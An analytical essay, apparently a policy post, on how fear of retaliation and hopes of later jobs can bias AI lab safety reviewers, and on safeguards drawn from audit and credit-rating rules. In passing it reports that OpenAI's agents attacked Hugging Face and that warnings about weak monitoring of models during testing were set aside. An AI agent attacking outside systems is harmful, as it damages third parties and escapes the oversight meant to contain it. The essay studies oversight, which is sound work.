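The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Understanding AI points out that a company which had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial can't reassure employees much. Suppose a tester thinks there is a one-in-four chance that OpenAI dismissed the three for their advocacy, and that if it did, an awkward report would give her a one-in-ten chance of losing her own job. Her overall risk is only 2.5%, but she can avoid it by writing "moderate" instead of "high".

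Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of the concerns they raised before and after October. OpenAI told employees in a memo that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, which include an open culture and clear rules for working with outsiders.

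On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will work as embedded assessors. The rules leave less room for informal conversation than an anxious employee might want. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the organisations, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

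If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Requiring OpenAI's involvement may protect trade secrets, but a tester who is afraid of her manager is unlikely to ask the company for permission to tell the assessors about it.

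### David Robinson and the pace of launches

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at around the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

He criticized OpenAI's culture. He wrote that the company fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He objected to its habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he attributed this habit to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

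Robinson also thought OpenAI lacked relevant experience. In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called the core of this critique "substantial and correct". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

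None of these criticisms is a claim that OpenAI punished anyone. A company can rush its reviews and treat its reviewers kindly, and another can be careful about its products and vindictive towards critics. The claims about OpenAI need different evidence:

| Claim | About | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers for their safety work | Retaliation | Their own account; OpenAI denies it |
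| Remaining staff are afraid to raise concerns | Fear of retaliation | Korbak's report of what colleagues told him |
| Executives set aside a warning about poor monitoring to keep launches on time | Culture | Lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times |
| The pace of launches prevents enough care | Culture | Robinson's experience |

The third claim in the table is that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers' letter that Constantin describes, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, fear did not stop the employees from speaking up, but their warning did not help.

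Ignoring reviewers can weaken a review even if nobody threatens them. A tester who has asked twice for more time and been told that the date is fixed may not ask again. She may also have less to report, because three days of testing will find fewer flaws than three weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for change but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. His departure removed one critic. If the most critical reviewers are the most likely to leave, those who remain will on average be less critical, even if none of them changes her mind.

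### How much could fear explain?

A reviewer who fears her current boss is likely to be lenient towards any team whose launch the boss cares about, even if she doesn't want to work there, while a reviewer who hopes for a new role is likely to favor mainly the team she wants to join.

By that test, fear explains little of the favouritism in the public records. Supervisors had no evident reason to press patent examiners to favour the particular firms that later hired them. Fear also doesn't explain why credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but apparently not those of other firms.

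The audit experiments are less clear-cut. In Eller's fraud case, participants put the chance of silence at 22% for an auditor about to join management and 10% for one staying in audit. Hope of a management job does not explain the 10%, so fear could account for up to nearly half of the silence expected from the auditor about to move. Fear is a weaker explanation for the other 12 points, because participants did not expect that auditor to face significantly higher personal costs.

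Those 12 points could still include some of a different kind of fear, that of losing a promised role. An auditor who has been told he will join management next spring may treat the job as already his, and a harsh report could take it away. No experiment so far has separated this fear from the hope of getting the role.

Fear of the present employer could also explain some of the company data. Firms that rotate auditors into management had worse accounts, but executives who pressure their auditors may also like rotation, since a newcomer on a three-year assignment is easier to overrule than someone with 15 years in the job. In that case, the pressure would cause some of the harm attributed to rotation. The surveys suggest that such pressure is common enough for this to matter. Fear of the present employer could also explain why analysts at Moody's who often downgraded companies were less likely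 to rise inside the agency.

At a lab, the same people may decide whether a reviewer is promoted and whether they keep their current role. OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of its Safety Advisory Group every year, so members have reason to please the same executives whether they want to keep their seats or get a bigger job. The company's reorganisation also put safety staff under a vice president with research responsibilities, who can now affect both their current jobs and their next ones.

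A lab could use its own records to tell whether reviewers defer because they fear dismissal or because they expect a new role. Suppose its ten reviewers escalated 20 concerns in the quarter before a colleague's dismissal and 12 in the quarter after. If the number fell equally among reviewers who want product jobs and those who don't, fear would be the better explanation, provided the models had not become safer and the escalation rules had not changed. If the concerns disappeared only from reviews of teams that the reviewers hoped to join, the lab would have found the effect of an expected role.

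## Safeguards for reviewers who may change roles

A lab can limit how much its reviewers' interest in other jobs affects their reports, even though it can't eliminate that interest. It can make reviewers wait before they change roles, reassign a review if the reviewer is discussing a job with the team under review, or recheck a reviewer's past reviews after she leaves. It can also make safety work worth staying in. Audit firms, rating agencies and governments already have similar rules, but no lab appears to have published a test of any of these safeguards. Researchers in other fields have studied the temptation to please a future employer far more than the remedies, so the case for each safeguard depends mostly on which incentive it changes.

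### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes the expected role more distant and less certain. In the small model of a softened finding, a reviewer with a 50% chance of joining the team reports a flaw of severity 7 as a 6, and the launch goes ahead. If a year's wait cuts her chance to 20%, she reports 6.6 and the lab blocks the launch.

The best-known rule of this kind in accounting is section 206 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller, chief accounting officer or equivalent officer worked for the firm and took part in auditing the company during the year before the new audit begins. An auditor can still take one of these jobs right away, but the company must then find another audit firm, so both the company and her firm have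 a reason to make her wait.

Section 206 covers only future roles at the very top of the client's management. An auditor could leave to run the client's largest factory immediately. The section also deals mainly with audits after the move, when her former colleagues would be checking accounts she is responsible for. It doesn't require anyone to re-examine the audit she did while hoping for the job.

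Research on timing gives some support for barring reviewers from joining a team for about a year after they review it. Credit analysts' work on their future employers' securities got worse only in their last year at Moody's, and stock analysts slanted their forecasts in the year before they moved. A twelve-month ban would therefore cover the riskiest reviews. But a reviewer who knew about the ban could plan to spend the year on a neutral team, and might still want to please the product manager.

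The ban's main drawback in a lab is that a good tester may have reviewed almost every product team. If she has tested six of the eight teams in a year, she can't take most of the company's product jobs. She may leave for a rival or, if she foresees this, never join the red team, as Tabakovic and Wollmann feared talented people would do at the patent office. A lab could reduce this problem by applying the ban only where her rating helped to decide a launch.

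A year is also a long time at these companies, and each of OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness held the job for less than that. If the ban applies only to people who request a transfer, it does not cover reorganisations such as OpenAI's in July 2026.

### Stepping aside during job talks

Stepping aside takes a reviewer off a review once she is discussing a new role, which is when she is most likely to get it. US criminal law similarly bars federal executive branch officials from working on matters that would affect the finances of an organisation they are negotiating with for a job.

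External auditors have a similar duty under the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An audit team member who seeks or is offered a job with the client must tell her firm promptly and leave the audit until she has rejected the offer or stopped looking. The firm should then consider whether someone needs to check the work she has already done.

The rules for internal auditors are more specific about past work. The Institute of Internal Auditors' current Global Internal Audit Standards, in effect since January 2025, presume that an auditor is not objective if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months. An auditor who ran the payroll department until March should therefore not audit it in June.

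That 12-month test does not cover an auditor who hopes to run payroll next March. The standards also require auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and not to let their own interests unduly influence them, and a job offer from the payroll department would plainly be a conflict. But her employment history would not reveal the offer, so she or someone else who knows about it has to recognise the conflict.

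The main weakness of requiring reviewers to step aside over a possible job is that the rule can take effect too late. A reviewer can hope for a job for months before anyone mentions it, and a strict rule gives her and the hiring manager a reason to postpone the conversation until the review is over. A lab could apply the rule earlier, from the first contact about a possible job, but it would still rely on the reviewer or the manager to report that contact.

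Stepping aside can also hurt the reviewer, because she has to tell her current boss that she may leave, perhaps for a job she won't get. If the lab treats that as disloyalty, few reviewers will disclose their plans. Recusals hurt the lab most when few employees have the relevant expertise. If only two can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, losing one of them in the week before a launch means either a delay or a less thorough review.

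### Look-back reviews

A look-back review influences the reviewer before she changes roles, because she knows that someone may later compare her report with the evidence. In the small model, this raises k, the weight she gives to accuracy. If k doubles from 1 to 2, a reviewer with a 50% chance of getting the role understates a flaw of severity 7 by half a point instead of a full point, so she reports 6.5, which is just enough to block the launch.

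The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and a later Securities and Exchange Commission rule require US rating agencies to review an analyst's past work when she joins a company she helped to rate, or a firm that issued, underwrote or sponsored securities she helped to rate. The agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced those ratings, going back one year. If it did, the agency must promptly decide whether to change the rating and tell investors about the conflict.

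Under this rule, the lab re-examines a reviewer's work only after the reviewer has taken the new role. If five testers want the same product job and all soften their findings about the team, the lab would re-examine the work of the one who got the job but not the work of the other four.

A look-back may also come too late. If a lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. By contrast, a rating agency can correct a rating at any time, and a lab can add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers.

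The best evidence for this safeguard is the study of loan officers, who reported more bad news when they expected a successor to take over their borrowers. But the successors had a reason to expose old problems, because they would otherwise be blamed for them. A tester's colleagues may prefer to overlook old problems if they hope to move to product teams themselves and don't want harsh reviews of past work to become normal. Someone outside the red team should therefore check the tester's past work.

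Look-backs burden a lab less than a ban on moving. If a tester rated six of the team's launches in a year and each takes two days to recheck, rechecking them all takes twelve working days. But the lab must have kept complete test logs and a list of the tests she considered and dropped. Without that list, a look-back can show that she rated a password leak too mildly, but not that she avoided looking for a worse one.

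### A career in safety, and who sets the pay

Reviewers have less to gain from a product job if they can reach the same pay and rank in safety. A high salary alone doesn't reward strictness, but promoting reviewers whose findings later prove correct would reward accuracy.

A lab can weaken its reviewers' independence through its promotion decisions, as Moody's may have done by promoting fewer of the analysts who often downgraded companies. A safety team that promotes the testers whom product managers find easiest to work with would have the same problem, even if none of them left the team.

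Reviewers who spend their whole careers in safety may lose touch with how engineers build the products, and managers may respect them less. The lab could lend product engineers to the red team as advisers on how a system works, and leave the severity ratings to reviewers who intend to stay in safety.

A lab that rotates people through the top safety review job can borrow safeguards from internal audit. Richard Chambers of the Institute of Internal Auditors worried that a finance executive rotating through the top audit job would make a colossal error, deliberately or not, because of her relationship with the finance chief, who had been her boss and might be again. FM magazine lists the five safeguards he proposed in 2013, which transfer fairly easily to the head of a lab's red team.

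| Safeguard for a rotating audit chief | Equivalent for a head of red-teaming | Past work or future role |
|---|---|---|
| The audit committee understands the risks of rotation and helps to select and evaluate the chief | A board committee helps to choose her and appraise her work | Both |
| The committee pays particular attention to the area the chief came from and expects to return to | The committee looks closely at her reviews of that team | Both |
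| If possible, the chief reports to someone outside that area | Her boss has no responsibility for that team | Both |
| The terms of the rotation discourage a return to the same area | The lab normally places her on a different team afterwards | Mainly future role |
| The assignment lasts at least five years | She stays long enough to learn the work | Mainly future role, by postponing it |

These safeguards deal with a future role more fully than the 12-month test. But they are advice to boards about one senior person, while a red team may have dozens of testers whom no director has met. Chambers did not test the safeguards, though the first two resemble the audit committee oversight that Christ and colleagues linked to less harm from rotation.

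The current boss's power over pay also matters. In the institute's survey that year, 37% of 554 internal audit managers in North America said their audit chief reported administratively to the chief financial officer, and 33% said the chief executive. Chambers preferred reporting to the chief executive, and the US Federal Reserve had recently encouraged banks with more than $10 billion in assets to adopt that arrangement.

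Reporting to the chief executive would help less in an AI lab, because the chief executive normally decides whether to launch. A board committee could instead approve the pay and dismissal of the head of safety review, who could set her staff's pay from a budget that research and product executives don't control. The arrangement has to cover pay because salaries remained a way to interfere at Boeing after the company restructured.

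The drawback is that directors know little about the daily work. They may judge the head of review by something easy to count, such as the number of severe flaws her team reports, which would give her testers a reason to exaggerate.

### A second reviewer and a record of dissent

A second reviewer can catch a softened finding before the launch if she scores the evidence without seeing the first rating and has no prospect of joining the team herself.

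A lab doesn't have to repeat every review. Suppose it does 40 reviews a year, each taking five days. Repeating them all would take 200 days. Rescoring the logs of every review at a day each would take 40 days, and repeating eight reviews in full would take another 40. If the lab picks those eight at random, reviewers won't know in advance which of their reviews it will repeat. Kofman and Lawarree's model of random outside audits supports this approach as long as the second reviewers are honest.

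The second reviewer also needs time to run a few tests of her own. If the first tester never tried a session longer than an hour, the logs will contain no evidence of problems that appear only in longer sessions, and both reviewers will find them reassuring. Without that time, her check could become a formality, as supervisors' approval mostly was at the patent office.

Sometimes the reviewers still disagree after comparing their evidence, or an executive overrules both. Sending the board an unedited written record makes it harder for the executive to present a disputed rating as settled. The record also protects the reviewer if the flaw later causes harm, which gives her a reason to be accurate.

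Asking reviewers to volunteer their dissent may not work well, since auditors in an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose gave the audit committee lower risk ratings than they gave management. A lab could instead have every reviewer record a severity rating before the group discussion and send all the ratings to the board. If the ratings were 7, 7, 8, 6 and 4, directors could ask about the spread without any reviewer having had to come forward as a dissenter.

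The company's lawyers may dislike such a record because an opponent could use it in court. OpenAI faces this risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company over what the state's attorney general calls an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. A lab that expects lawsuits may encourage reviewers to settle disagreements in conversation, and then the board would never see them.

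### Rules written for AI labs

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, includes a safety and security chapter that calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One of its examples is giving the staff who assess severe risks suitable incentives and enough independence to encourage unbiased assessments. The prospect of a later product or management role could bias those assessments, but the passage lets each company choose its own safeguard, which could be a cooling-off period or something much weaker.

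The one-page White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is less specific. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that it contains no instructions on how evaluators should conduct their reviews. The labs and evaluators therefore have to settle any conditions about conflicts of interest themselves. OpenAI has described its commitment under the accord as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

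### A red-team lead gets an offer

A hypothetical case shows where the rules apply and where they don't. A lab plans to release a coding agent on 1 June. In March the product's manager announces he is leaving, and the lead of the red team starts to consider taking his job. In April she drops a planned test of very long sessions because the schedule is tight. By 10 May she has found that the agent sends passwords to outside websites in 6 of 50 attempts, and she is about to rate the flaw "high", which would delay the launch. On 12 May the vice president for coding products offers her the manager's job, starting 1 July.

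The offer could pull her either way, because she would inherit the flaw but the vice president who chose her wants the launch.

If the lab adopted each outside rule in turn, the results would be quite different.

| Rule, as a lab might adopt it | What it would require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors' 12-month test | Nothing now; it would apply if she returned to the red team within a year of managing the product and had to review it | The offer, unless she or the lab treats it as a conflict under the general duty |
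| The five safeguards for audit chiefs | The board committee looks closely at this review, and her terms discourage her from taking the job | Nothing forces her to stop work on 12 May |
| Accountants' rule on job offers | She reports the offer at once and stops reviewing the product until she declines it | Her hopes since March, unless they count as seeking the job |
| Section 206 | The red team can't begin another review of the product until a year after she last worked on one | The May report, which nobody has to recheck |
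| Rating agencies' look-back rule | After 1 July, someone rechecks her reviews of the product from the past year | Everything, if she softens the report and then declines the job; otherwise it comes after the launch |

The accountants' rule works best here because it takes effect before the launch, but it also gives the vice president a way to remove a strict reviewer. If he expects her to rate the flaw "high", he can offer her a job, wait for her to step aside and hope that her replacement is milder. The lab could prevent this by barring product executives from approaching a reviewer about a job while her review is open. It could also pass her unfinished findings to the replacement and let someone outside coding products choose that person.

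Her deputy would be a poor choice because she writes his appraisal until July, and he may hope to follow her to the product team or succeed her. A tester from another reporting line has fewer reasons to please anyone involved.

None of the five rules would reliably uncover the test she dropped in April. She may have had a good reason, and even she may not know whether the manager's job influenced her. A replacement who can choose some of her own tests might run the long sessions and find a worse flaw. If the replacement starts on 13 May and needs ten working days, she can finish before 1 June. If the offer had come on 25 May, the lab would have had to choose between postponing the launch and accepting a weaker review.

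### Who pays embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators avoid the most direct form of the conflict, because no manager at the lab sets their pay or decides their promotion. But the lab can still hire them later, and the organisation that employs them may want the lab's money, business or cooperation.

METR has the strongest position of the evaluators at Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems that is broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

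METR says it receives no funding from the major labs, although it gets free access to their models, according to the French technology site Clubic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because it came out of an AI safety movement to which Anthropic has close ties. Shared friends and beliefs can influence a judgement even when no one is paid. Experiments by Moore and colleagues make this plausible, since participants privately sided with a client even when they earned nothing by doing so.

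Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is also working without payment during its six-week pilot at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. The general policy of Apollo Research, another evaluator at OpenAI, lets labs pay it a fair market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These limits remove the simplest form of bribery, but an evaluator who relies on repeat contracts can still have a reason to keep the client happy.

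Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture directly for the first phase of its work, although Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract is unlikely to create such dependence. Anthropic has also said that governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

### Commercial ties and the next contract

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern than the fee. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition if the joint group counts as significant, which seems likely.

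This tie could also recreate the problem of reviewers expecting later roles. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation, and one of its evaluators might hope for a later job in the Accenture group that works with Anthropic. She could then have a reason to please Anthropic without leaving her employer. A rule against taking jobs at Anthropic would not cover such a move, though there is no evidence that anyone has made one.

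Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused, according to a report by The Information cited in the newsletter thezvi. A purchase would have made all of Goodfire's evaluators employees of an OpenAI company. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though a company that has attracted one offer may expect another. Goodfire's assessment is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to inspection.

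Even an unpaid evaluator with no commercial ties depends on the lab for future access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. At Anthropic, new evaluators start with narrower access and less freedom to publish, and may gain more of both as the company comes to trust them. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to be careful with secrets at first, but an evaluator who hopes for better access later may hesitate to embarrass the company.

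This kind of concern has affected how evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Reuters, they told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that careful people can feel pressure to choose their words with the lab's future cooperation in mind, even when they have no product job in view.

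OpenAI's agreement with Transluce contains some protection. Transluce can report publicly which access it requested and whether OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Screening may keep out someone with a stake in a rival, but OpenAI has little reason to reject a person who hopes to work there.

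### Later jobs at the lab

Restrictions on later employment are the least developed part of these arrangements. Clubic's detailed account of METR's terms at Anthropic covers shares, financial dependence, secrecy and publication, but mentions no limit on taking a job there afterwards. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention one either. The "cool off periods" that OpenAI lists in its protocols would address this conflict if they apply to jobs at OpenAI after an assessment. If they only keep evaluators away from rival labs, they would mainly protect trade secrets.

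The labs have been thinking about rivals. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This might make evaluators less independent, because a small organisation that can place its best people at only one lab has more to lose if that lab ends the arrangement.

The evaluators' own standard may not fill the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent assessments, and Transluce plans to use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a lab offering an evaluator four times their salary, plus equity, in the middle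 of an assessment. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic who regards many of these organisations as captured by the industry, but his point about job offers doesn't depend on that view.

Apollo Research's policy requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to step aside from evaluating it. Shares would clearly count. A signed job offer probably should too, because it is worth money to the reviewer, but an informal conversation about future openings is harder to classify. Apollo could remove the doubt by naming job discussions in the policy.

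Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Under US law, a senior examiner who had continuing responsibility for a bank during at least two of her last twelve months in the job may not work for that bank, even as a consultant, for a year after leaving her agency. A lab and an evaluator could include the same rule in their contract.

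A one-year ban would be hard on evaluators, because the labs they assess are among the main employers of people with their skills. Some might refuse to join METR or Apollo if it meant giving up a later job at Anthropic or OpenAI. The lab could reduce the burden by limiting the ban to evaluators who worked inside the lab and letting the evaluator's organisation pay them for part of the waiting period.

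Publishing reviewers' job moves would be much less burdensome. US rating agencies must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission when certain former employees join companies they helped to rate, and the commission makes the reports public. If labs and evaluators published similar reports that named the assessments each person had worked on, outsiders could at least read those assessments more carefully.
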